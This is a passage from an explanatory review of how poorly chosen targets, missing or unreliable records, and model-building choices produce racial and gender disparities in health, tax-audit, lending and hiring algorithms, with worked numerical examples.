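After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the result on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the algorithm's data and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They measured the reduction on existing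 records because the manufacturer had not yet released the change. The measure also counts chronic conditions, which is close to what the new target was designed to capture. Still, the reduction shows that a large part of the disparity came from the target, because only the target changed.

### Is need the right standard?

The manufacturer chose cost because one purpose of the programme was to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. If so, avoidable cost would be a better target even if a hospital's only aim were to save money.

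A harder objection is that need is also a proxy. The hospital wants to help the patients who would benefit most, and a person with six well-managed conditions may gain less from a dedicated nurse than someone with two uncontrolled ones. Benefit is the difference between how a patient would do with the programme and without it, and no record contains both outcomes. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues make the same assumption when they judge the algorithm by patients' health.

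*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) tests how much is lost under that assumption by comparing programmes that choose people by risk with those that choose by estimated benefit. In simulations with fairly accurate estimates of benefit, choosing by benefit consistently did better, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people whether or not the help worked. But real datasets can contain too little information to predict who will benefit.

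This objection weakens the case for chronic conditions as the ideal target more than it weakens the finding about cost. To defend the original scores, one would have to show that Black patients benefit considerably less from the programme than equally ill white patients. The hospital's data contain no such estimate, and the laboratory results make such a difference seem unlikely, since closer care can lower high blood sugar and blood pressure. Measuring the benefit in dollars saved would bring back the original problem, because a patient who gets little treatment has little spending to cut, however much healthier the programme makes them.

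### What later studies add

Few organisations can observe the quantity they want to predict, so later researchers have looked for ways to limit label bias without a better target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that leaving information out of a model can help. If two people have the same age and number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area, the one in the heavily policed area is more likely to be arrested again. But police there catch a larger share of offences, so the same arrest record may reflect fewer crimes. Adding the neighbourhood to a model would then improve its predictions of arrest but worsen its predictions of crime.

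Their general rule is that an analyst should leave out a feature if, among people who are alike on the model's other features, it tends to rise with either the recorded target or the true outcome and fall with the other. They tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost, but one used 150 features and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it enrolled more Black patients. The rule is difficult to apply elsewhere because it depends on the true outcome, and an analyst who lacks that outcome has to make an assumption about it.

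Another 2025 approach is designed to detect a distorted target from a small sample. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied it to the health-cost problem with 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, and identified the least biased of the same three targets. This could make it easier to test a target before building a system around it, though someone still has to propose a better alternative.

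In hiring and admissions, models are often trained to predict a person's judgement. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat this case separately from outcomes that are measured badly. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied how prejudice in such judgements passes into a model. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and distorted the scores by adding an average of b points for men and subtracting the same for women. They then trained models on the application text, with no field for gender. To measure the resulting bias in the models, they made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues.

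For an ideal model, they derive the formula

bias = baseline bias + 2b × d

where d is how much more likely the male version is to look like a man's application, judging by the data the model uses. In their data d was 0.91, so the model would absorb about nine-tenths of the gap. If the assessors gave men one extra point and took one from women, the model's preference for the male version would grow by about 1.8 points. The bias that Isley and colleagues added is artificially uniform, and they treat the original scores as correct. Their result does show how strong redundant encoding can be in written applications.

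Label bias may also do more damage than a shortage of data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and, separately, reduced the group's share of the records. The false labels harmed fairness much more, mainly by making models miss qualified members of that group.

An organisation's options depend on why it lacks the right target. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates quantities that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes a person commits, from those that an organisation could measure at some expense, such as detailed health needs. When the quantity cannot be observed, it recommends checking whether an evaluation holds up under several plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to that quantity. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity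 of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) warns against relying on any single proxy and adds a comparison with an outcome the model should not be predicting. For example, a hospital could test whether its need score predicts spending better than it predicts several reasonable measures of health.

### Tax audits and the choice of what to detect

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about one return in 200. It does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns. But Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 audits, and found similar gaps in four other years.

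The researchers inferred race from each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, using public data on how common each is among Black and non-Black Americans. If F, S and G stand for these three facts, the method calculates

P(Black | F, S, G) ∝ P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black)

and scales the result so that the probabilities of being Black and not being Black add up to one. It assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated within each racial group, which is probably false, so the researchers checked the results against about 2.5 million taxpayers whose race appeared in North Carolina's voter records. The estimated probabilities were reasonably accurate.

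The researchers used these probabilities to make a lower and an upper estimate of the gap in audit rates. For the lower estimate, they split each return between the groups, so a taxpayer with a 60% probability of being Black counted 60% towards the Black audit rate and 40% towards the non-Black rate. This method partly mixes the two groups, and it gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points. For the upper estimate, they fitted a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black. This gave 1.34 points, which is probably too high because names and neighbourhoods also reflect income and other things that affect audits. The North Carolina data supported treating the two figures as limits on the true gap.

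Most of the disparity arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and moderate incomes. The disparity was partly due to Black taxpayers claiming the credit more often, since the IRS audits claimants more than most people. But the IRS also audited Black claimants at a higher rate than other claimants, 3.00% compared with 1.04% by the lower estimate.

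To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know who had underpaid, including people the IRS would not normally have audited. They used the IRS's research audits, for which the agency selects returns at random and checks nearly every line. They ranked the EITC claimants in this sample by different objectives and selected the same overall share, 1.45%, each time.

| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
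|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest wrongly claimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underpayment, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underpayment, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

The direction of the disparity depends on what the IRS tries to detect. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules, for example because the child did not live with the taxpayer for more than half the year. Black claimants made such errors more often, and the researchers suggest that differences in marriage rates and family structure contribute. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

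The objective explains only part of the gap. Even with perfect knowledge of who had wrongly claimed credits, the gap would be 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.96 in practice. Elzayn and colleagues found that prediction errors probably account for some of the difference.

Selecting returns by predicted total underpayment would also find more money, an average of $10,164 per audit rather than $5,952. However, it would require more work. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with about $23 for other EITC returns. The extra money found would far exceed the extra cost, but with its present staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

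This is label bias if the agency's goal is to recover unpaid tax, because wrongly claimed credits are a poor proxy for that tax and using them puts more of the burden on Black taxpayers. If the agency instead wants to protect the credit from misuse, the target may be the right one, and the dispute is about policy. Congress does not require the IRS to put credits ahead of other errors. A subcommittee on fairness in tax administration wrote, in a letter published by the Treasury Department (2024), that outside pressure to crack down on overpayments had influenced how IRS staff set up the algorithms.

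The IRS's measure of audit success has a similar weakness. The agency tries to keep down its "no-change rate", the share of audits that bring in no extra revenue. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the IRS counts an audit as successful if the taxpayer doesn't reply. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers are more likely not to respond. Because the agency uses past results to plan new audits, it could keep selecting people who don't answer its letters and take this as evidence that it is finding errors.

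The IRS has since changed its approach, with fewer EITC audits, a new scoring model and two pilot projects, one of which tests the finding about business income. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes (TIGTA), describes these changes. As of May 2025, the IRS had no results to report and had not set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap.

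### What access to the inside reveals

Comparing selection rates alone would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the hospital's records but 17.7% of those who automatically qualified for enrolment. Data on patients' health showed that the algorithm disadvantaged them, and spending data, together with knowledge of what the algorithm was built to predict, explained why.

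Without such data, analysts can easily settle on the wrong cause. Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, for example, marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and most accounts blame prejudice in the company's past hiring. Isley and colleagues point out that a model trained on fair decisions could behave the same way if its data lacked some job-related quality that differed between men and women, because it would use signs of gender as a proxy for that quality. In that case the remedy would be better features, whereas prejudice in past hiring would call for different labels.

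The IRS showed some members of the tax-audit team how it selected returns, but did not allow them to publish details that would help people avoid an audit. The team therefore built its own models. It argued that the agency's objective caused the disparity in audits, citing public documents that describe that objective and its own model of wrongly claimed credits, which produced a similar disparity. This evidence is strong but less direct than in the hospital case, where the manufacturer changed the target and measured the result.

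Researchers seldom get this much access to a working system, because companies treat their algorithms as trade secrets and the law protects tax records. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the tax study became possible after President Biden ordered federal agencies in 2021 to assess their effects on racial equity, and Treasury economists began working with Stanford researchers. Obermeyer and colleagues got their data from a hospital that used the algorithm, without help from the company that made it. Other customers of such companies may hold similar records, including the outcomes needed to check whether a product predicts what they bought it to predict.

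## What company records show about missing and unreliable data

An organisation can choose a sensible target and still get a biased model from its records. It may have too few records of some group, or plenty of records but features that predict well for one group and poorly for another. The recorded outcomes may be past human decisions, along with any prejudice that shaped them. Or the organisation may know the outcomes only for the people it hired, treated or lent to. One dataset can have all these faults, but they distort a model in different ways, and collecting more data fixes only some of them.

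### Too few records of a group

Sampling bias arises when the people in the data differ systematically from the people an organisation will use the model on. It often happens because organisations use the data that is easiest to collect. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of marketers who calibrate a campaign on customers in one area and then run it everywhere.

*Bias by Design?* describes gaps in the data of AI4HealthyAging, a Spanish research project on age-related diseases. The hospitals were in cities, so few rural patients took part, and one study recruited at a private hospital, whose patients tend to be wealthier. In a study of hearing loss, the standard list of occupations had no category for homemakers. When the team added one, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. The people without hearing loss also tended to have more education, which often means quieter work.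 A model could therefore treat education as protection against hearing loss when the real cause was noise at work. The reviewers interviewed staff and looked at limited summary data but tested no models, so they could not say how much worse the predictions would be for the missing groups.

A model's estimates for a group are erratic when the company has few records of that group. If half of a group would succeed in a job and a company has records of 25 of them, the success rate on file could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. With 2,500 records, it would almost always be between 48% and 52%. Small samples also make it hard to check for bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that checks on small groups, such as those defined by race, gender and age together, produce false alarms as well as missed bias. It proposes calculating in advance how large a disparity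 would have to be for a check on a group of that size to detect it.

### Thin credit files

Even when a group is well represented in a dataset, the features may predict poorly for its members. Some features become less reliable once an organisation starts to rely on them. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of admissions tests, which students with money can prepare for and retake, so the same score comes to mean different things for richer and poorer applicants.

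Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit-bureau files on 50 million people to study weak features in American mortgage lending. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted which mortgage applicants would fall seriously behind on a debt within two years. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen person who keeps up with payments above a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

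To test whether the scoring method caused the gap, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 applicants, about 23% of whom belonged to minorities. They tried training a separate model for each group and reweighting the records so that both groups counted equally. Neither change meaningfully narrowed the gap, so it did not come from fitting the models to the larger group at the smaller group's expense.

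The score was less accurate for people with few credit accounts on record, with an AUC of 0.72 for those with one or two and 0.85 for those with ten to fourteen. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default, which also made the score less informative. Differences like these in people's credit files explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The rest was concentrated among people with no default on file. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of these people had borrowed from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records didn't narrow the gap. Less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict.

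An unreliable score can cost good applicants a loan even if it is right on average. A lender that knows a score is unreliable will put less weight on it and more on what is typical of similar applicants. Simplified to a single score, Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender gives

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average

where w is larger for more reliable scores. Suppose the average is 60 points, the lender approves anyone it estimates at 75 or more, and an applicant's file gives a score of 90. If w is 0.8, the estimate is 84 and she gets the loan. If her file is thin and w is only 0.4, the estimate is 72 and she doesn't.

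They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in minority applicants' scores is 2.2 times that for other applicants. Making the scores equally precise would raise minority approval rates by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Approval rates for low-income applicants would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also reveal more bad risks. These estimates assume a simplified market with competitive lenders and bell-shaped distributions of risk, so they are less certain than the measured differences in AUC.

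### When knowing the group would help

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which data on race and gender would have improved a model. The study examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019, with approval and pricing fully automated. Loans to women earned an annual return of 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for loans to men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

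They compared profits because default rates can mislead. If a lender approves everyone whose risk of default is below 10%, a group whose members mostly have a 2% risk will default less often than a group whose members mostly have an 8% risk, even though the lender applies the same rule to both. But if the lender sets interest rates to match risk, loans to every group should be about equally profitable. This platform aimed for somewhat higher returns on riskier loans, which should have made loans to Black and male borrowers slightly more profitable than others.

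Coots and colleagues traced part of the difference to the risk estimates, which were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. Women therefore paid too much for their level of risk. Including race and gender in the model would correct the estimates, but fair-lending law forbids it.

This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's finding that separate models hardly helped, because the two studies measured different things. If a model overstates every woman's risk by the same amount, the error doesn't change how it ranks women against one another, so their AUC stays the same. Information about a group can therefore correct the overall level of its members' scores without improving how the model ranks them.

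The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues built a substitute from the same features. American lenders generally can't ask for borrowers' race or gender, so both were estimated from names and addresses. The profit figures cover only people who received loans, so they can't show whether the platform wrongly refused others.

### Amazon's résumé tool

Employers often train models on earlier judgements about people, as MultiCo did with its appraisals. Such a model can reproduce the prejudices in those judgements and still pass its tests.

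The most cited case is Amazon's abandoned résumé tool. Dastin's (2018) Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, relied on five anonymous people who knew the project. From 2014, a team that grew to about a dozen people built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, which rated candidates from one to five stars. They trained the models on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

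Amazon made the models neutral to those terms but could not rule out bias from others. By early 2017 it had disbanded the team, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random.

Dastin does not report what outcome the models predicted, so it is hard to say why they penalised women. A model that scored résumés by their similarity to those of past recruits would mark down the word "women's" merely because it was rare among them. A model that compared successful applicants with unsuccessful ones should do so only if women had succeeded at a lower rate than men, or if the word was a proxy for something else. A shortage of women in the data could therefore explain the penalty in the first kind of model but not in the second.

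The report also gives no ratings by sex, so it is unknown how large the disparity was or whether any woman lost a job because of it. Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had seen the recommendations.

### A lending example of selective labels

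A lender doesn't find out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans. Half of each group are strong applicants, 90% of whom would repay, and half are weaker applicants, 70% of whom would repay, so 80% of each group would repay overall. Loan officers can tell strong applicants from weaker ones in an interview but don't write down what they learn. They approve 800 people from group A, half of them strong and half weaker. They distrust group B and approve only 400 of its members, all of them strong.

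| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay if approved | 800 | 800 |
| Approved | 800 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 640 | 360 |
| Repayment rate among approved loans | 80% | 90% |
| Repayment rate if rejections count as defaults | 64% | 36% |

A model trained on the approved loans that can tell the groups apart will predict repayment rates of 90% for group B and 80% for group A. If the lender then approves everyone with a predicted rate of at least 85%, it will accept all of group B and none of group A. The officers' prejudice against group B will have produced a model biased in favour of group B. Once the group's weaker applicants have loans, its repayment rate will fall to 80%, which will hurt both the lender and the additional borrowers who default.

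Other past practices would have pushed the error the opposite way. If the officers had approved 400 of group B's weaker applicants, perhaps under a scheme for people whom other banks had refused, the records would show a repayment rate of 70%. If they had chosen applicants by lottery, the recorded rate would have been roughly right. The number of approvals alone is therefore not enough to predict whom the model will favour. The error also doesn't shrink as the records accumulate, since ten times as many loans approved in the same way would again show repayment rates of 80% and 90%.

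Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, observe that some hiring models count everyone who didn't get an interview as a failure, which amounts to assuming that recruiters were always right to reject them. If the lender counted rejected applicants as failures too, group B would look much worse than group A, as the last row of the table shows.

### What researchers assume about missing outcomes

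Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, the lender can only place each group's repayment rate within a wide range. Any number of group B's 600 rejected applicants might have repaid, from none to all, so the group's true rate could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. For group A, which has 200 rejected applicants, the range is 64% to 84%. Because these ranges overlap, the lender can't tell from its records which group is more likely to repay.

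Ranges like these can sometimes still show whether a decision rule can be improved. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) measure accuracy by wrong decisions and fairness by the gap in approval rates between two groups. They test whether there is any possible set of missing outcomes under which no alternative would improve on the current rule. If there is none, they construct a rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. The result is theoretical, and its application to real data is still in preparation.

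Researchers can get precise answers by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that rejected applicants would have done as well, on average, as approved applicants with the same recorded features. The assumption fails in the lending example because the officers chose people by something they never recorded, and it would give the wrong figure of 90% for group B. Researchers also need some approved people of every type. Even if the lender had recorded which applicants were strong, it would have no weaker borrowers from group B to learn from, and would have to assume that such applicants behave like the weaker borrowers in group A.

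Blattner and Nelson also tried to observe rejected applicants by checking whether they fell 90 days behind on credit cards, car loans or home-equity loans. Most applicants had at least one such debt. But the researchers needed data on people who got mortgages to check how well these defaults predict mortgage default, so they couldn't check this for people who didn't get one. Someone without a new mortgage to pay may also find it easier to keep up with a car loan.

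They also used the exams in which regulators check whether American banks lend enough in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans there shortly before an exam, and the additional defaults indicate how risky the additional borrowers are. If a bank makes ten more loans than usual and sees three more defaults, the estimated default rate of these borrowers is 30%. The actual estimates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, which gives no sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard. This method assumes that an exam affects lending only by making the bank more lenient. It measures risk among people close to the cutoff and gives little information about those whom a bank would refuse at any time.

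### Interviewing people in order to learn about them

An organisation can get some of the missing outcomes by accepting people it knows little about. Li and colleagues tested this on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, finance and data science at a large American company, from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their details, and the company hired about a tenth of those it interviewed.

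The researchers used interviews from 2016 and 2017 to train a model that predicted whether the company would hire an applicant if it interviewed them. A standard model simply chooses the applicants with the highest predictions. Their alternative also gives credit for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is larger for applicants whose features are rare in the training data. If a share p of n past interviewees have a single yes-or-no feature, such as a theatre degree, the formula gives an uncertainty of √((1 − p)/(np)) for an applicant who has it. With 2,500 past interviewees, this is about 0.10 if 4% have the feature and 0.02 if half do. As the company interviews more people with the feature, the bonus shrinks, and the ranking of applicants who have it then depends on how well those interviewees have done.

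| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models also chose more women than the recruiters did. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its choices fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. They then tried the standard model with quotas that matched each group's share of the applicant pool, and only about 10% of its choices would have been hired. The quotas applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick members of a group even when the batch contained few strong applicants from that group.

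The company never used any of these models. Li and colleagues knew the race and gender of all applicants, interviewed or not, so their figures on who would be interviewed are reliable. Their figures on hiring are less reliable because many of the applicants the models selected were never interviewed. To fill the gap, they assumed that outcomes were missing at random and gave more weight to interviewees of a type that recruiters seldom picked. For example, if recruiters interviewed one in ten applicants of some type, each of those interviewees would count as ten applicants.

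The assumption is more plausible here than in the lending example, since recruiters never met the applicants and saw little that the researchers didn't. The researchers could also test it, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot talent that the records missed, the few applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters let through, but they did not.

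Another test looked at people who got an interview only because they happened to have a lenient recruiter. The company hired about 8.5% of those the exploring model scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. This comparison depends less on the missing-at-random assumption, but given the reported margins of error, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The company's managers decide who is hired, so a model that predicts hiring can inherit their prejudices however widely it explores. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Li and colleagues also did not see either model learn noticeably during the 16 months they studied, so the case for exploration's long-run benefits rests on theory and simulation. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reports a simulation in which a method given only approved borrowers' outcomes reached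 the same low disparity as one given everyone's. The simulated borrowers differed only in a ten-point credit score, which makes them much easier to learn about than job applicants.

### When collecting more data helps

More records help most when a group is underrepresented in the data and the records are otherwise sound, as with the rural patients missing from the Spanish hospital studies. For people with thin credit files, a lender needs more useful information about each person. Payday-loan records gave the models new information but did not narrow the gap. People also build a credit history mainly by getting credit, so a refusal can keep a file thin and lead to further refusals. A better scoring formula won't break this feedback loop.

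If the labels are past judgements, or if an earlier decision determined whose outcomes are on file, the organisation needs a different measure of success or outcomes for people it would normally have refused, rather than more of the same records. Interviews to collect this information take staff time, and a lender that approves riskier applicants to see whether they repay loses money on some of them and leaves those borrowers with debts they can't pay.

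Collecting more data also reduces privacy, and the loss can be greatest for people with the least on file. For Blattner and Nelson's study, the credit bureau matched its files to a marketing database by name, address and social security number, then removed the identifying details before sharing the data. A scoring company that wanted payday-loan records would have to collect them on real applicants, many of them poor, and in this study that intrusion would have brought no improvement. In the Spanish project, data-protection rules and ethics reviews limited what researchers could gather, and some teams had to shorten their protocols because patients found them too demanding.

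Data on race and sex are sensitive too, but using them to check a model for disparities is less intrusive than using them as inputs to the model. An auditor can work with a sample and keep it away from the people who make decisions, whereas a model that uses race or sex requires those data for every applicant.

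## What computational experiments show about building the model

A company that chooses a sensible target and has complete records can still build a model that works badly for some of the people it covers. Researchers who study model building mostly experiment on public datasets, because few companies let outsiders rebuild their models.

### How a representative sample can still fail a minority

Suppose 90% of a company's customers have a true value of 50 on some quantity and 10% have a value of 60. An analyst has a perfectly representative sample and fits the simplest possible model, a single number c that serves as the prediction for everyone. Minimising the average squared error means choosing c to make

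0.9 × (c − 50)² + 0.1 × (c − 60)²

as small as possible. The answer is the overall average, 51, which misses by 1 for the majority and by 9 for the minority. A sample ten times as large would give the same answer. Minimising the average absolute error instead would give 50, which is perfect for the majority and misses by 10 for the minority. Both results illustrate the warning from De-Arteaga and colleagues about representative samples.

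An extra feature is useful if it helps predict who has the higher value. If every minority customer had the feature and no one else did, the model could correctly predict 60 for the minority and 50 for everyone else. Real features seldom separate groups this well. If only half of the minority had the feature, the model would predict 60 for that half and about 50.5 for everyone else. The average error for the minority would fall by almost half, but the error for minority customers without the feature would rise slightly, to about 9.5.

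The analyst could also fit a separate model for each group. Here that removes the error completely, but only because everyone in a group has the same value. In practice people vary, and the smaller group's model has fewer records to learn from. If individual values have a standard deviation of 20 around their group's average, an average of n minority records will typically be off by about 20/√n. With group averages of 50 and 60, the separate estimate needs only five minority records to beat the shared estimate of 51. With averages of 50 and 51, the shared estimate is off by only 0.9 for the minority, so the separate estimate needs about 500 minority records to beat it. A separate model also requires the company to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and fair-lending law forbids lenders to use race or sex in this way.

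Reweighting makes some records count for more during training. If each minority record counts nine times, the two groups have equal weight and the best single prediction is 55. The minority's error falls from 9 to 5, the majority's rises from 1 to 5, and the average squared error rises from 9 to 25. Reweighting redistributes the error but gives the model no new information, which may be why it improved Blattner and Nelson's credit models so little.

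Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, found a similar trade-off in tests on four datasets. A standard form of reweighting reliably reduced disparities but often made the predictions worse. Their main tests used artificial records with noise added to protect privacy, so the drop in prediction quality could be larger or smaller on ordinary data.

### Removing one preparation step at a time

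Besides cleaning the records, analysts put numbers on a common scale, turn categories into numbers and drop features that seem unhelpful. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured how such steps affect disparities in 37 published pipelines, which contained 69 steps and used five datasets. For each step, they built a second pipeline without it, or with an alternative if the pipeline could not run without the step. They trained both versions on the same 70% of the records and compared their predictions for the remaining 30%, repeating this ten times.

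The simplest measure counts the people whose result the step changes. Suppose that among 100 women, a step turns six rejections into approvals and two approvals into rejections, a net gain of four percentage points. Among 100 men, it turns one rejection into an approval and three approvals into rejections, a net loss of two percentage points. The step then shifts the results by six percentage points in women's favour.

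One example from Biswas and Rajan uses German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 bank customers. A pipeline that reduced the number of features in two steps predicted good credit for women and men at almost the same rate, with women half a point ahead. Without those steps, men were 11.7 points ahead. Biswas and Rajan traced the change to the step that kept only the highest-scoring features, which moved 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women from good credit to bad. That difference of 2.5 points is much smaller than the 12-point change they attribute to the step. In a test set of 300 people, these percentages amount to about ten people at most. Biswas and Rajan also found that results on their two smallest datasets varied a good deal from one random split to the next.

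The patterns that held across several datasets are more convincing. The largest effects came from resampling, in which analysts add or delete records until the two outcomes, such as repayment and default, are equally common. Resampling increased disparities in three of the four datasets where it was tested. It can leave groups unequally represented, and deleting records at random can remove much of the little data a model has on some group. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) gives a similar warning about random deletion. Keeping only the few most predictive features also tended to widen disparities, whereas dropping only the features that failed a statistical test had little effect.

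Putting numbers on a common scale was mostly harmless, but even this step had opposite effects in two German Credit pipelines that used different kinds of model. A company therefore has to test each step in the pipeline where it will run, rather than rely on a list of safe and unsafe steps. Such tests may also reveal steps that do no good, since several of the steps that lowered accuracy most also had large effects on disparities.

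### When cleaning the data makes things worse

Companies that retrain their models every night have no time to check records by hand, so they use software to find and repair errors. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024) used five public datasets about income, credit and heart disease to test the effects of such repairs. They trained 26,400 models, some on repaired records and some without the repairs, and compared them. The repairs addressed missing values, outliers (unusually high or low numbers) and outcomes that software flagged as probably wrong.

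Guha and colleagues used two measures of fairness, predictive parity and equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is the half of equalized odds that concerns people who deserve the good outcome, such as applicants who would repay a loan. The table shows how often each repair made a statistically significant difference when they compared groups by sex, race or age alone. In the remaining cases there was no clear change.

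| What the software repaired | Accuracy better / worse | Predictive parity better / worse | Equal opportunity better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 44% / 13% | 31% / 22% | 15% / 37% |
| Outliers | 22% / 48% | 15% / 24% | 4% / 49% |
| Outcomes flagged as wrong | 62% / 24% | 33% / 48% | 81% / 5% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations of dataset, group, model and repair method, so they show how often a repair helped or harmed, not by how much. The last row is the least certain because it covers only 21 combinations, compared with 108 for missing values and 189 for outliers.

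Filling in missing values would usually satisfy a developer who looked only at accuracy, but it worsened equal opportunity more than twice as often as it improved it. However, when the researchers compared people by two attributes at once, such as Black women with white men, filling in missing values improved predictive parity in 52% of cases and worsened it in 6%.

The way these repairs work suggests why they can backfire. Software often fills a gap with the average or most common value, and the model is then trained on this guess as if it were recorded data. For categories such as occupation, Guha and colleagues got better results by giving missing entries their own label. In the census data, occupation is often missing because the person is under 18, so a missing entry can indicate age.

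Repairing outliers can overwrite correct values. A common rule takes the range that contains the middle half of the values and flags anything more than one and a half times the range's width beyond either end. If the middle half of customers earn between $30,000 and $50,000, this rule flags everyone who earns more than $80,000, and the software may then replace their real incomes with the average. The rule worsened fairness in 50% of cases, compared with 25% for a rule based on standard deviations.

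The repairs to outcomes are harder to interpret. The software reversed the outcomes it flagged as probably wrong, and nobody could check whether they were wrong because the datasets have no verified version. Guha and colleagues also tested the models against the original outcomes, which might contain the same errors.

Guha and colleagues divided their results into 40 cases, each combining one dataset and attribute, one kind of error and one fairness measure. In 37 cases, at least one repair method did not worsen fairness, and in 17 at least one improved both fairness and accuracy. Such experiments are also prone to error. The researchers found that the testing software they had built on sometimes matched results to the wrong cleaning method, so they fixed the fault and ran their whole study twice.

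### Many models with about the same accuracy

Model multiplicity arises because accuracy depends only on the number of mistakes, regardless of whom they affect. Suppose a company has 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. One model is wrong about 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, while another is wrong about 85 and 15. Both models are 90% accurate, but the error rate for group B is 20% with the first and 7.5% with the second.

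*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) uses multiverse analysis, a method borrowed from psychology. A psychologist analysing an experiment makes many small choices, such as which participants to exclude, and different choices might have given a different result. In a multiverse analysis, the researcher runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports the whole range of results.

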